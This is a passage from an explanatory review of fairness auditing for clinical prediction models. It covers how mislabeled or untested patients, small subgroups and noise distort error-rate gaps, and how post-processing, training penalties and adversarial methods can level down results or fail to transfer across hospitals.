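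A classifier trained on these records may instead learn to copy them. If it flagged the 60 diagnosed patients and nobody else, its measured TPR would be 100% and its measured FPR 0%. If it did this in every group, it would satisfy equalized odds but still miss 40% of the ill people in this group.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, calculated how far such hidden cases can move the error rates. If 40 ill people are hidden among the 940, the true FPR is lowest when the classifier flagged all of them (82 of 900, or 9.1%) and highest when it flagged none (122 of 900, or 13.6%). The FNR is much less certain, between 12% and 52%, because the ill group is much smaller and 40 people make up a large share of it.

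Unrecorded cases can also make a gap look smaller than it is. Fogliato and colleagues applied their method to the COMPAS recidivism score, which had a lower measured FPR for white defendants. They assumed that white defendants had reoffended as often as Black defendants but that the police had caught them less often. Under most assumptions about which uncaught reoffenders the score had flagged, the true racial gaps were larger than the measured ones.

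### Which patients doctors test

Many medical datasets record a patient as healthy if nobody ordered the relevant test. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) call this "disparate censorship" when doctors test one group less than another, and "undertesting" when the difference remains among patients with the same risk. A model trained on such data may underestimate the undertested group's risk, and doctors who rely on it may then order even fewer tests for that group.

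In the simulations, undertesting didn't always make the model worse for one group. If the groups have the same symptoms and risks, a model can't distinguish them and ranks patients equally well in both. The gap in AUC between the groups grew when doctors undertested the group with more disease, but it was at most 0.01 when they undertested the group with less.

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment with images in which researchers relabeled 25% of the ill people in one group as healthy. Accuracy for that group fell more in datasets where a model could easily tell the groups apart.

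Both experiments scored the models against the true diagnoses. A hospital has only the recorded diagnoses, so it could measure a higher FPR in the undertested group even when the model is equally good for both groups.

Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, measured how much testing differs by race at emergency departments in Boston and Ann Arbor, Michigan. They paired visits by Black and white patients with the same age, sex, complaint and urgency score. In Boston, doctors ordered a blood culture, which can reveal a serious infection, at 10.3% of the white patients' visits and 9.5% of the Black patients'. Doctors ordered troponin, a blood test for heart damage, more often for Black patients (19.3% of visits) than for white patients (17.2%). Results in Ann Arbor were similar.

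Differences this small can't create a large gap in the FPR. Suppose doctors miss 8% of the ill people in one group and none in the other. (The relative difference in blood cultures is about 8%.) With the classifier in the example, the first group's measured FPR would be 10.6% instead of 10%. But the comparison may understate the problem, because it leaves out people who never reach an emergency department, and the pairing used only about half of the Black patients' visits in Boston.

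### When the record is correct but care was unequal

In *Machine Learning, Health Disparities, and Causal Reasoning*, Goodman, Goel and Cullen (2018) replied to the article by Rajkomar and colleagues that many researchers cite on the harm of false positives. They agreed that an algorithm may predict less accurately for a disadvantaged group, for example because researchers studied too few of its members. But they thought a deeper problem arises when an algorithm accurately predicts a stand-in for the outcome of interest and social inequality has affected that stand-in.

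In a well-known case, a commercial program used predicted healthcare costs to measure how much care patients needed. As Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024) explain in *What is Fair?*, less money is spent on Black patients than on similarly healthy white patients, so the program selected too few Black patients for extra care.

Goodman and his coauthors imagined an algorithm that spares cancer patients futile treatment by predicting who will soon die. Suppose patients from some minority groups have died sooner in the past. If their tumors resist the drugs for genetic reasons, withholding treatment may be right. If they died sooner because doctors treated them badly, withholding treatment would repeat the injustice. In either case, the algorithm could have the same TPR and FPR in every group, so we can't tell from the error rates which explanation is true.

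In *Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer*, Carbunaru, Neshatvar and colleagues (2024) predicted who would die within five years of having their bladder removed, and used equalized odds to check the model for fairness. They wrote that criteria based on error rates are unsuitable when the outcome may be biased, but had no major concern about bias in their data. However, they cited evidence that treatment for bladder cancer differs by sex and race. Even a correctly recorded death may therefore reflect worse care.

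*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) similarly concludes that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data reflect real disparities, and that researchers should state their assumptions about what caused the differences.

The editorial's final test is a randomized trial in which more people do better with the algorithm than without it, every identifiable group gains something, and no group is harmed for another's benefit. Such a trial would also avoid the problem of missing diagnoses if the researchers checked everyone's health in the same way instead of relying on the tests doctors happened to order. It would need many patients from every group.

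### Remedies for missing diagnoses

The simplest remedy is to count errors only among patients whom doctors tested. But doctors tend to test people who seem ill, which distorts the FPR. Suppose a quarter of the healthy people in each of two groups have symptoms, and the classifier wrongly flags 28% of those with symptoms and 4% of those without. The true FPR is 10% in both groups. If doctors test everyone in one group and only people with symptoms in the other, the FPR among tested patients is 10% in the first and 28% in the second, so the group that doctors test less again seems over-flagged.

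Models trained only on tested patients can also perform badly on untested ones. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, from patients whose heart arteries doctors had examined with a catheter. The models predicted who would then get a stent or bypass surgery, with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77 among such patients. Among untested patients, their AUC for a major cardiac event within 30 days was 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing.

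The researchers' explanation is that a patient with a normal-looking ECG has a catheter exam only if something else is alarming, such as severe symptoms or a blood test. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease. The two AUCs measure different outcomes, which could explain part of the drop. But models trained on types of heart attack visible on an ECG still reached AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71 among the untested patients.

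Other remedies estimate what the missing tests would have shown, and each needs an assumption that is hard to check:

- **Weighting** counts each tested patient several times, to stand for similar patients whom nobody tested. If doctors test one in 50 patients of some type, each of those tested counts 50 times, so a few people can determine the result. Nobody can stand for a type of patient whom doctors never test.
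- **Filling in diagnoses** gives each untested patient an estimated probability of illness, retrains the model on the estimates, and repeats both steps. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, found that this brought the groups' ROC curves closer together without lowering the AUC, in simulations and in a partly simulated sepsis task. It assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk whether or not a doctor tested them. That is false if doctors order tests because of something they see but don't write down.
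- **Adding outside knowledge** allows for such unrecorded differences. The method in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (2023) requires researchers to know how common the disease is overall. It also assumes that doctors test according to risk, except for a limited set of characteristics that may sway them.
- **Correcting for label errors** requires an estimate of how often each group's labels are wrong. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, showed the danger of skipping this step, with an invented example in which a quarter of one group's labels are wrong. The best classifier for each group on its own has a true TPR of 100%. A single classifier forced to have equal TPRs on the recorded labels has a true TPR of only 67% in the mislabeled group and 50% in the other.

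It is also hard to tell whether the labels or the model caused a gap. *KAISEN* (2026) describes an auditing tool that was right every time when only the labels were at fault. In a small test where both the labels and the model were at fault, it attributed the gap to the model in four runs and to the labels in two.

The most direct remedy is to test a random sample of the people doctors did not test. In the first example, testing 100 of the 940 people recorded as healthy would reveal about four who are ill. That would show that some ill people are recorded as healthy, but it would give only a rough estimate of how many, since four in 100 is consistent with a true share from 1% to 10%.

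### How chance affects the rates

More data doesn't fix wrong labels. With a million patients, the measured FPR in the first example would still be 13%. But more data does reduce chance variation, which depends on the number *n* of healthy patients in the group:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{FPR} \times (1-\text{FPR})}{n}}$$

With 100 healthy patients and a true FPR of 10%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so about 95% of samples give a measured FPR between about 4% and 16%. Halving this range takes four times as many healthy patients.

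The TPR is usually less certain because fewer people are ill. If the group also has ten ill patients and a true TPR of 80%, the margin of error is about 25 points in either direction. The equalized odds difference is the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps, so it may mostly reflect chance in the TPR when a disease is rare. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026), a study of rare findings on chest X-rays, recommends publishing the number of cases and the uncertainty along with each group's error rate.

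Carbunaru and colleagues' test data included only about ten Asian women. The model's F1 score for them was 0.82, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.95. A positive result meant predicted death within five years, so an FPR for this group would be based on the roughly three women who survived that long.

### Why noise inflates FPED

FPED sums each group's absolute distance from the overall FPR, so chance errors above and below it add up instead of canceling. Suppose ten small groups and one very large group all have a true FPR of 10%. If each small group has 100 healthy patients, chance moves its measured FPR by 2.4 percentage points on average, and FPED comes to about 0.24.

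| Healthy patients in each small group | 95% range of the measured FPR | Expected FPED |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% to 16% | 0.24 |
| 400 | 7% to 13% | 0.12 |
| 1,600 | 8.5% to 11.5% | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 9.4% to 10.6% | 0.02 |

The true FPED is zero in every row. In the earlier example with three groups, one group's FPR was three times another's and FPED was only 0.1375. A study with many small groups could therefore report a higher FPED for a classifier with equal true FPRs than for one with a threefold disparity. Small groups also inflate the equalized odds difference, but less. With 100 healthy patients in each small group, the gap between the highest and lowest measured FPR would average about 0.09.

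Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved that the average distance from the mean overestimates the true differences between groups for this reason, and their simulations showed the same for the gap between the highest and lowest groups. When they split the same 5,000 people into more groups, the overestimates grew. A classifier can therefore look less fair by race than by sex only because the data have more racial categories.

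### Confidence intervals, minimum sizes and pooling

Researchers often calculate confidence intervals by resampling (bootstrapping). They draw patients at random from the data, with some patients appearing more than once and others not at all, recalculate the measure, and repeat this about a thousand times. The interval is the range covering the middle 95% of the results. This works reasonably well for one group's FPR if the group isn't too small.

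Resampling fails for sums like FPED because each resample adds noise to rates that are already noisy. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance and calculated 95% intervals for the variance between groups. None of the 1,000 intervals contained the true value of zero. When they subtracted the variance expected from chance, including the part that resampling adds, more than 99% of the intervals contained zero.

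FPED needs a different check. Researchers can shuffle the group labels among the healthy patients many times and recompute FPED each time, which shows how large it typically is when group membership is unrelated to false positives. If the shuffled labels typically give an FPED of 0.24, a measured FPED of 0.24 is not evidence of a gap between the groups.

Another common remedy is a minimum group size, such as the cutoff of 100 notes in the hospital-notes study. This removes the noisiest rates, but it also drops the patients in those groups from the comparison. *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* left out two Alaska Native patients and three Pacific Islanders, and Carbunaru and colleagues excluded similar groups in advance. Two or three patients are too few for a reliable rate, but readers may take a group's absence from the table to mean that nothing is wrong, so it is better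 to print the counts. A cutoff should also apply to healthy patients for the FPR and to ill patients for the TPR, because a group of 100 may include only five people with the disease.

The pneumonia study included 33 patients aged 85 or older. For one model, the average of this group's TPR and FPR gaps was 0.26, with a bootstrap interval from 0.10 to 0.41. The true gap is probably smaller, because the measure uses the absolute value of each gap, so noise pushes it upward, and because this was the largest result among nine models and 12 groups.

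Pooled estimates keep small groups in the analysis by moving each group's measured rate toward the overall rate, with the furthest moves for the smallest groups. Suppose the overall FPR is 10%, and true group rates typically differ from it by 3 points. A group with a measured FPR of 16% and a standard error of 3 points would get an estimate of 13%, halfway to the overall rate. With a standard error of 1 point, the estimate would be 15.4%. Pooling assumes that the groups' true rates cluster around a common average. If one small group has an unusually high true FPR, pooling will hide part of the disparity.

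*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) describes a method that uses patients without a verified diagnosis to make group estimates more precise. This could save a lot of work, since labeling a medical image takes 2 to 15 minutes. But the estimates are unreliable if doctors chose whom to test and the untested patients differ from the tested ones in ways the records don't show.

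### Broad racial categories

Merging small groups into a broad one makes the rates more precise but can hide differences. Suppose the FPR is 8% for 800 healthy Chinese patients and 18% for 200 healthy Indian patients. The combined rate for "Asian" patients is 10%, and if the rate for white patients is also 10%, neither measure shows a gap in FPR.

Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues looked for such differences in 418,000 emergency visits at the Boston hospital (*Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, 2023). They divided four broad groups into 26 specific ones, such as Korean, Cape Verdean and Puerto Rican patients. Their models predicted three outcomes: admission to the hospital, death or intensive care, and a return visit within 72 hours. For every outcome and every broad group, at least one specific group's FPR differed significantly from the broad group's.

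Performance also varied more within the broad groups than between them in nine of 12 comparisons. Small groups have noisier rates, which could have caused this, so the researchers repeated the analysis with the broad groups cut down to a similar size. The variation between the broad groups was still smaller than the variation within them. The data came from only one hospital, so the same groups may not stand out elsewhere.

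The FPR tended to be higher in groups where the outcome was more common. For example, doctors admitted Brazilian patients less often than white patients as a whole, and the model made fewer false positives and more false negatives for Brazilian patients. But this model predicts a doctor's decision to admit rather than a disease. Chang and colleagues found that doctors at the same hospital admitted 37.7% of white patients and 35.0% of the Black patients paired with them. Some "false positives" in the admission model may therefore be people whom doctors should have admitted.

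### Intersecting groups

Groups defined by several attributes shrink quickly. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 healthy patients, of whom 10% are Black. If half of the Black patients are women and a fifth of those women are over 75, there are only 100 Black women over 75. Their measured FPR could be 4% or 16% by chance when the true rate is 10%.

Merging small groups with others is a poor solution when the combination of patient characteristics matters. Gao and colleagues note that chest X-ray models underdiagnosed groups such as Hispanic women. The pneumonia study had too few patients for detailed combinations of race and ethnicity, so it compared non-Hispanic white patients with everyone else. That comparison could miss a problem that affected only Hispanic Black patients.

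If the true false positive rate is 15% for older Black women and 10% for everyone else, a study needs about 300 healthy older Black women to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they make up 1% of healthy patients, the study needs about 30,000 healthy patients in all, unless the researchers deliberately include more older Black women.

A statistical model needs fewer patients if it assumes that the effects of race, age and sex combine in a simple way. For example, if being Black multiplies the FPR by 1.5 and being over 75 doubles it, the model predicts that the rate triples for Black patients over 75. It estimates each effect from all the patients, so it needs few who have both attributes. But it will underestimate the FPR for older Black women if they face an additional risk that neither younger Black women nor older white women share.

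## What happens when a classifier is made to satisfy equalized odds

If a hospital finds a gap in error rates that neither missing diagnoses nor small numbers of patients can explain, a developer can adjust the classifier's output or train a new classifier with equal error rates as part of its goal. Both approaches can narrow the gap, but often partly by making results worse for the group that had better ones.

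### Adjusting a finished classifier

Hardt and colleagues showed how to adjust any classifier to satisfy equalized odds by changing some of its flags at random. Their method uses each patient's group and flag, along with the groups' error rates, but not the patients' medical data, and it doesn't retrain the model.

In the earlier example, the classifier has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in group A, and a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 16% in group B.

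The developer first works out which rates are possible in each group. In group A, the developer could keep every flag (an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 80%), flag nobody (0% and 0%), flag everybody (100% and 100%) or reverse every result (90% and 20%). These are the corners of a four-sided figure on an ROC plot, and randomly changing some results can produce any point inside it. Group B's figure also has corners at (0%, 0%) and (100%, 100%), but its other two are at (16%, 70%) and (84%, 30%).

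Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie in both figures. Here all of B's figure lies inside A's, because the classifier is better for group A on both rates. Random changes can't make the classifier better at telling ill from healthy patients in group B, so the groups can have equal rates only at a point that B can already reach.

The developer then picks the point with the lowest expected cost. If *p* is the prevalence in the two groups together, the cost per patient is

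$$\text{cost of a missed case} \times p \times (1-\text{TPR}) + \text{cost of a false alarm} \times (1-p) \times \text{FPR}$$

Minimizing this is a linear program, a standard type of problem in which the quantity being minimized and all the constraints are linear. It has four unknowns: for each group, the chance that a flagged patient keeps the flag and the chance that an unflagged patient gets one. The minimum is at a corner of the overlap. When 10% of patients are ill, that corner is B's current pair of rates if a missed case is between about 2 and 25 times as bad as a false alarm. If a missed case is less than about twice as bad, the classifier that minimizes it while satisfying equalized odds flags nobody.

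Group A now has to move to a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 16%. Suppose its flagged patients keep their flags with probability *s* and its unflagged patients get one with probability *r*. Then

$$0.80\,s + 0.20\,r = 0.70 \qquad 0.10\,s + 0.90\,r = 0.16$$

The solution is *s* = 0.854 and *r* = 0.083. The method therefore drops about 15% of group A's flags at random and flags about 8% of its unflagged patients at random. For 1,000 patients in group A, of whom 100 are ill, the result is:

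| | Flagged before | Flags dropped | Flags added | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 80 | 12 | 2 | 70 |
| Healthy | 90 | 13 | 67 | 144 |

The classifier now misses ten more ill patients in group A and gives 54 more healthy ones a false alarm. The PPV falls from 47% to 33%. Nothing changes for group B. Yet the equalized odds difference falls from 0.10 to zero and the false positive equality difference from 0.06 to zero, so a reader who saw only those figures would think the adjustment had worked perfectly.

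The method is less crude when the developer has the patients' scores, because each group then has a full ROC curve and can have its own threshold. If the curves cross at a useful point, one fixed threshold per group is enough. Otherwise the group with the better curve needs two thresholds. The classifier flags patients who score above the upper one, doesn't flag those who score below the lower one, and decides at random for those in between. A doctor would struggle to explain that random decision to a patient. Equal opportunity equalizes only the TPR, so it needs just one fixed threshold per group and no random draw.

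Even with scores, the adjusted classifier's TPR at any FPR can be no higher than the lowest TPR the original scores achieve for any group at that FPR. Hardt and colleagues also proved that if the original scores are close to the best possible, the adjusted classifier is close to the best one that satisfies equalized odds. A developer can therefore train a model in the ordinary way and adjust it to satisfy equalized odds afterwards.

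### Levelling down

Group A's loss is another example of levelling down, because nobody gains from it. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argued in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that fairness software often levels down and that this can rarely be justified.

In a hypothetical example, a program that predicts lung cancer misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer first changes some uncertain "low risk" results for Black patients to "high risk", which finds more cancers but also produces more false positives. Eventually there are too many false positives to continue, and a gap in TPR remains. The developer can still close the gap by changing some white patients' results from "high risk" to "low risk", but this causes more missed cancers among white patients without helping any Black patients.

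Software takes the second step because it usually searches for the most accurate classifier that meets the fairness condition. Changing a classifier's least certain results reduces accuracy only a little, and every group has some patients with such results. Raising one group's rate a little and lowering the other's a little therefore reduces accuracy less than raising the first group's rate until it matches the other's.

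Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the tutorial examples of two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, on census and credit data. In both, the gap between groups narrowed because the lower rate rose and the higher rate fell. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues' analysis of image classifiers, in which most fairness methods narrowed the TPR gap but lowered the average TPR in every group. Such losses are easy to overlook because researchers often report the gap between groups without the rates themselves.

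A similar problem arises with equal treatment rates. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of a treatment with side effects, where treating the same share of each group could leave both worse off. It recommends choosing the policy that is best for the worst-off group.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down in some cases, such as when groups compete for something scarce and one has an entrenched advantage. They don't think cancer screening is such a case, because finding fewer cancers in men doesn't find any more in women. That is true of the classifier, but the groups can still compete for scarce follow-up appointments. If healthy people from group A fill most of a clinic's CT slots, a higher threshold for group A would free some slots for group B. The random adjustment in the example would instead increase group A's demand for slots, because it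 raises the number of flagged patients in that group from 170 to 214.

### Minimum rates instead of equal ones

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring minimum rates instead of equal ones. A hospital might require a TPR of at least 80% in every group. Lowering the better-off group's rate would not help meet this requirement. They tested the approach on the census data by setting a minimum true negative rate (one minus the FPR). As they raised the minimum, the worse-off group's rate rose until it nearly matched the other group's, and then both rose together. Levelling up in this way typically reduces overall accuracy more than the usual methods do for the same gap between groups.

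In the example, group A already has a TPR of 80%. The developer could match this in group B by randomly flagging a third of B's unflagged patients, but B's FPR would rise from 16% to 44%. Among 1,000 patients in group B, 100 of them ill, this would find ten more ill patients and add 252 false alarms. Lowering the score threshold would be more efficient than flagging at random but would also add false alarms. If the hospital also set a maximum FPR of 10%, no random adjustment could meet both limits in group B.

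The paper openly recommends this trade. It proposes that designers deliberately produce more false positives for disadvantaged groups and pay for the extra follow-up, on the grounds that a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan. This is reasonable for a deadly disease when the follow-up is free and safe. But some groups already get more false positives, as Black women did from one mammography program, and setting only a minimum TPR could increase their false positives without limit. A hospital that sets a minimum TPR should therefore set a maximum FPR too, even if the current classifier can't satisfy both.

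### Better data for the worse-off group

To improve both rates for group B, the classifier has to get better at telling that group's ill patients from its healthy ones. This usually takes more data from group B or measurements that work better for it. If these changes raised B's TPR to 80% and lowered its FPR to 10%, equalized odds would hold without making results worse for anyone in group A.

Hardt and colleagues hoped that equalized odds would push developers to invest in the worse-off group. On this view, the losses in group A occur because the developer has not made that investment, and they put pressure on the developer to make it.

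The incentive may not work that way in a real market. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents an economic model in which a rule requiring equal accuracy can harm disadvantaged patients, even if the two groups differ only in how much it costs to improve the algorithm for them. The doctors in the model care about their patients but also earn money from using AI, and a single accuracy standard distorts their decisions about when to use it. The result is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often such harm occurs. In the meantime, patients in group A would bear the burden of pressuring the developer, although they had no part in choosing the training data.

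### Penalties during training

Other methods build fairness into the training itself. They don't need random draws, and most don't need to know a patient's group once the classifier is in use. The simplest adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{gap between the groups' error rates}$$

The number λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller gap. Training changes the model in tiny steps, most of which don't change anybody's flag, so the gap in the formula is usually a smooth stand-in calculated from the scores. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026), which tests such penalties on images of skin lesions and of eyes with possible glaucoma, warns that comparing methods at a single λ can be misleading. It also points out that the output gap can be small even when the evidence a model uses differs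 greatly between groups, because those differences can cancel out.

*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) presents a training penalty that focuses on whichever groups are doing worst. In each batch of 64 images, the method finds the group whose ill patients have the lowest average score and the group whose healthy patients have the highest, looking at age, race and sex together. The penalty applies when ill patients in the first group score below healthy patients from any group, or when healthy patients in the second group score above ill patients from any group. Making results worse for the better-off groups wouldn't reduce the penalty, so in principle the method improves results for the worst-off groups instead.

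They tested it on 3,300 eye scans for glaucoma and 82,282 chest X-rays for three conditions. To measure disparity, they divide the lowest group TPR by the highest, do the same for the FPR, and subtract the average of the two ratios from one. For groups A and B, the result would be 0.25. The table gives this measure averaged over age, race and sex.

| | Disparity, ordinary training | Disparity, with the penalty | AUC, ordinary training | Change in AUC |
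|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma | 0.354 | 0.226 | 0.845 | −0.006 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.254 | 0.127 | 0.749 | −0.007 |

Five older fairness methods reduced the disparity less in both tests and lowered the AUC more, by up to 0.061. A larger penalty reduced the gaps further but also lowered the AUC more.

The loss of accuracy is impressively small, but the disparity could have fallen because every group got more false alarms. FPRs of 5% and 10% have a ratio of 0.5, while FPRs of 25% and 30% have a ratio of 0.83, although the gap is the same. Kurian and colleagues don't give the TPR and FPR of each group, which would show whether this happened.

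Penalties look less attractive in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026), which compares 13 methods with ordinary training on seven image collections. The researchers tuned the settings of every method separately, including ordinary training. Their standard was fairness without harm, which requires that no group do worse than it would with a well-tuned ordinary model. One of the two medical collections, HAM10000, contains about 10,000 images of skin lesions, and the groups were younger and older patients.

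| | Overall AUC | AUC for the worse-off age group | Equalized odds score (100 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.884 | 0.847 | 86.8 |
| Penalty method GapReg | 0.850 | 0.826 | 98.2 |
| Penalty method MCDP | 0.830 | 0.803 | 99.5 |
| Random image changes | 0.891 | 0.847 | 88.4 |

Both penalties nearly eliminated the gap in error rates, but the model became worse at ranking patients in the group that was already worse off. MCDP also scored 99.6 for equal flagging rates, which is suspicious because skin cancer is more common in older people, so a useful classifier should flag more of them. When prevalence differs between groups, error rates and flagging rates can both be equal only if the classifier flags ill and healthy patients about equally often, for instance because it flags almost nobody.

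The last row is data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images to add variety. It raised overall accuracy without harming the worse-off group, although it isn't a fairness method. On the other medical dataset, where the groups were patients with lighter and darker skin, it raised the worse-off group's AUC from 0.884 to 0.902. The penalties did no harm there, and MCDP did slightly better than augmentation (0.905), so the harm the penalties did on HAM10000 isn't inevitable.

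Tan and colleagues concluded that many fairness methods don't reliably outperform careful ordinary training. They found that the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, affects both accuracy and fairness. Kurian and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method, so part of their penalty's advantage over the other methods might disappear if the learning rate were tuned separately for each.

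### Adversarial training and reinforcement learning

Adversarial training uses two models. One predicts the disease, and the other, called the adversary, predicts the patient's group from the first model's prediction. Training rewards the first model for predicting the disease correctly and for making the group hard to predict. If the adversary also receives the true diagnosis and the first model's prediction still doesn't help it predict the group, the first model satisfies equalized odds.

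Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, applied this to a classifier that used blood tests and vital signs to predict which emergency patients had COVID-19. They trained it on 114,957 patients who came to Oxford's hospitals before the pandemic and 701 with confirmed infections, then tested it on 72,223 later patients in Oxford and three other English hospital groups. They compared patients whose ethnicity was white, South Asian, Black, Chinese, mixed, other or unstated, and measured inequality by the standard deviation of the groups' rates, in percentage points.

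| | Spread of TPRs, ordinary → adversarial | Spread of FPRs, ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 3.9 → 2.2 | 5.7 → 5.4 |
| Portsmouth | 4.9 → 4.8 | 3.6 → 3.6 |
| Birmingham | 9.9 → 9.8 | 5.1 → 3.9 |
| Bedfordshire | 9.6 → 9.5 | 10.4 → 9.7 |

The method barely affected performance, changing the AUC by no more than 0.01, but most of the gains in fairness were tiny. Some of the groups were also very small. Birmingham had 41 Chinese patients, and about 4% of all its patients had COVID-19, so the TPR for Chinese patients there is probably based on about two people, and one more missed case would lower it by 50 percentage points.

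Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*, then tried reinforcement learning, in which the model earned a reward for each correct answer and a penalty for each wrong one. The reward was larger for patients from less common ethnic groups, and the penalty was larger for mistakes about infected patients, who were a minority. This makes small groups count for more during training, in the hope that error rates will converge, but it doesn't target equal rates directly.

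The model was again trained on Oxford patients, this time excluding those of mixed, other or unknown ethnicity. The table compares it with an ordinary neural network at the other three hospital groups.

| | Spread of TPRs, ordinary → reinforcement | Spread of FPRs, ordinary → reinforcement | Overall FPR, ordinary → reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | 6.6 → 4.7 | 2.8 → 3.7 | 37% → 49% |
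| Birmingham | 6.9 → 5.7 | 5.2 → 4.1 | 33% → 43% |
| Bedfordshire | 5.9 → 3.0 | 3.9 → 1.0 | 20% → 31% |

The error rates became more equal in five of the six comparisons, but at every site about ten to twelve more of every hundred uninfected patients got a false positive. The overall TPR rose clearly only in Bedfordshire, from 87% to 94%. In Portsmouth it fell by a point, while false positives became more common and less evenly distributed. The researchers recognized that low specificity strains hospitals and worries patients. The classifier was also meant to sort people into "COVID-free" and "COVID-suspected" areas, so an uninfected patient with a false positive could catch the disease in the second area.

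On a second task, predicting how patients would leave intensive care, the spread of FPRs between ethnic groups fell from 3.7 to 2.2 percentage points, while the overall FPR rose from 40% to 46%.

### From one hospital to another

The adversarial classifier was trained on data from Oxford patients. It narrowed the spread of TPRs by 1.6 points at Oxford but by only 0.1 at each of the other three hospital groups.

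Yang, Zhang and colleagues studied this problem on a much larger scale in 2024, using chest X-rays. They trained 3,456 models on images from Boston, using ordinary training and five other methods, some designed for fairness. Several of these nearly closed the gaps between groups in Boston with little loss of AUC, although the fairer models for "No Finding" tended to have larger gaps in calibration. They then tested the models on five other image collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

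The models with the best AUC in Boston tended to have the best AUC elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over reliably. The correlation between a model's fairness in Boston and its fairness elsewhere varied across 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic. It was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but −0.50 for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, where the fairer models in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations and only weakly positive in three more.

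A gap between groups can open even if a model gets worse for everybody. One model trained at Stanford missed disease about equally often in men and women there. In Boston, its rate of missed disease rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 percentage points for women.

Adjusting flags at random would be especially likely to fail when conditions change. Suppose a second hospital takes better images of group B's patients, so that the original classifier has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in both groups. If that hospital used the first hospital's adjustment, group A would have a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 16%, so the adjustment would create a gap between groups that would otherwise have equal rates.

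A hospital usually has to choose a model before anyone can test it on that hospital's patients. Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing, using only data from the original site. Models whose internal representation of an X-ray contained the least information about age, sex or race had smaller fairness gaps at other sites than models chosen for having the smallest gap at the original site. Adversarial training gave the best results of the six training methods. A likely reason is that a model can use age as a shortcut for disease, which works only where age and disease are related in the same way as at the original site. But removing such information isn't always right, since sex, for example, affects the risk of breast cancer.

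Later research hasn't solved the problem. *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes keeping a model fair when the data change as a fundamental challenge. *FairGen* (2026) presents a system that generates synthetic medical images to make training data more balanced. On three external datasets, its accuracy remained competitive, but its fairness results were mixed. Most developers don't test for the problem. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviews 78 studies of AI for ultrasound scans in pregnancy. Only 27 tested their model at a hospital that hadn't supplied training data, and 11 compared its performance between groups of mothers. None had tested a remedy for unfairness prospectively, on patients who came in after the researchers had settled their plan.

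Regulators could require such tests, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration didn't require validation at outside hospitals. They recommended that hospitals keep monitoring each group's results after they start using a model.

### Separate thresholds and the law

Neither American nor EU law sets a maximum gap in error rates for clinical tools, and separate thresholds by race are legally risky in both places. In the United States, a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act required hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex or age as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule didn't ban such inputs outright, but it didn't generally permit race-specific thresholds either. The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems, which include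 many medical devices, to check their data for bias, and lets them use data on race to do so under strict conditions. Those duties did not yet apply in late 2026. An older EU directive prohibits less favorable treatment by race in healthcare, except for measures that compensate for disadvantage. A lower threshold that finds more disease in an underdiagnosed group might fit that exception, but a higher threshold that only reduces another group's detection rate to match probably wouldn't. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, American courts have repeatedly accepted levelling down as a remedy for unequal treatment, while its status under EU law is more complicated. In 1971, for example, the US Supreme Court let the city of Jackson, Mississippi, close its public swimming pools instead of desegregating them.
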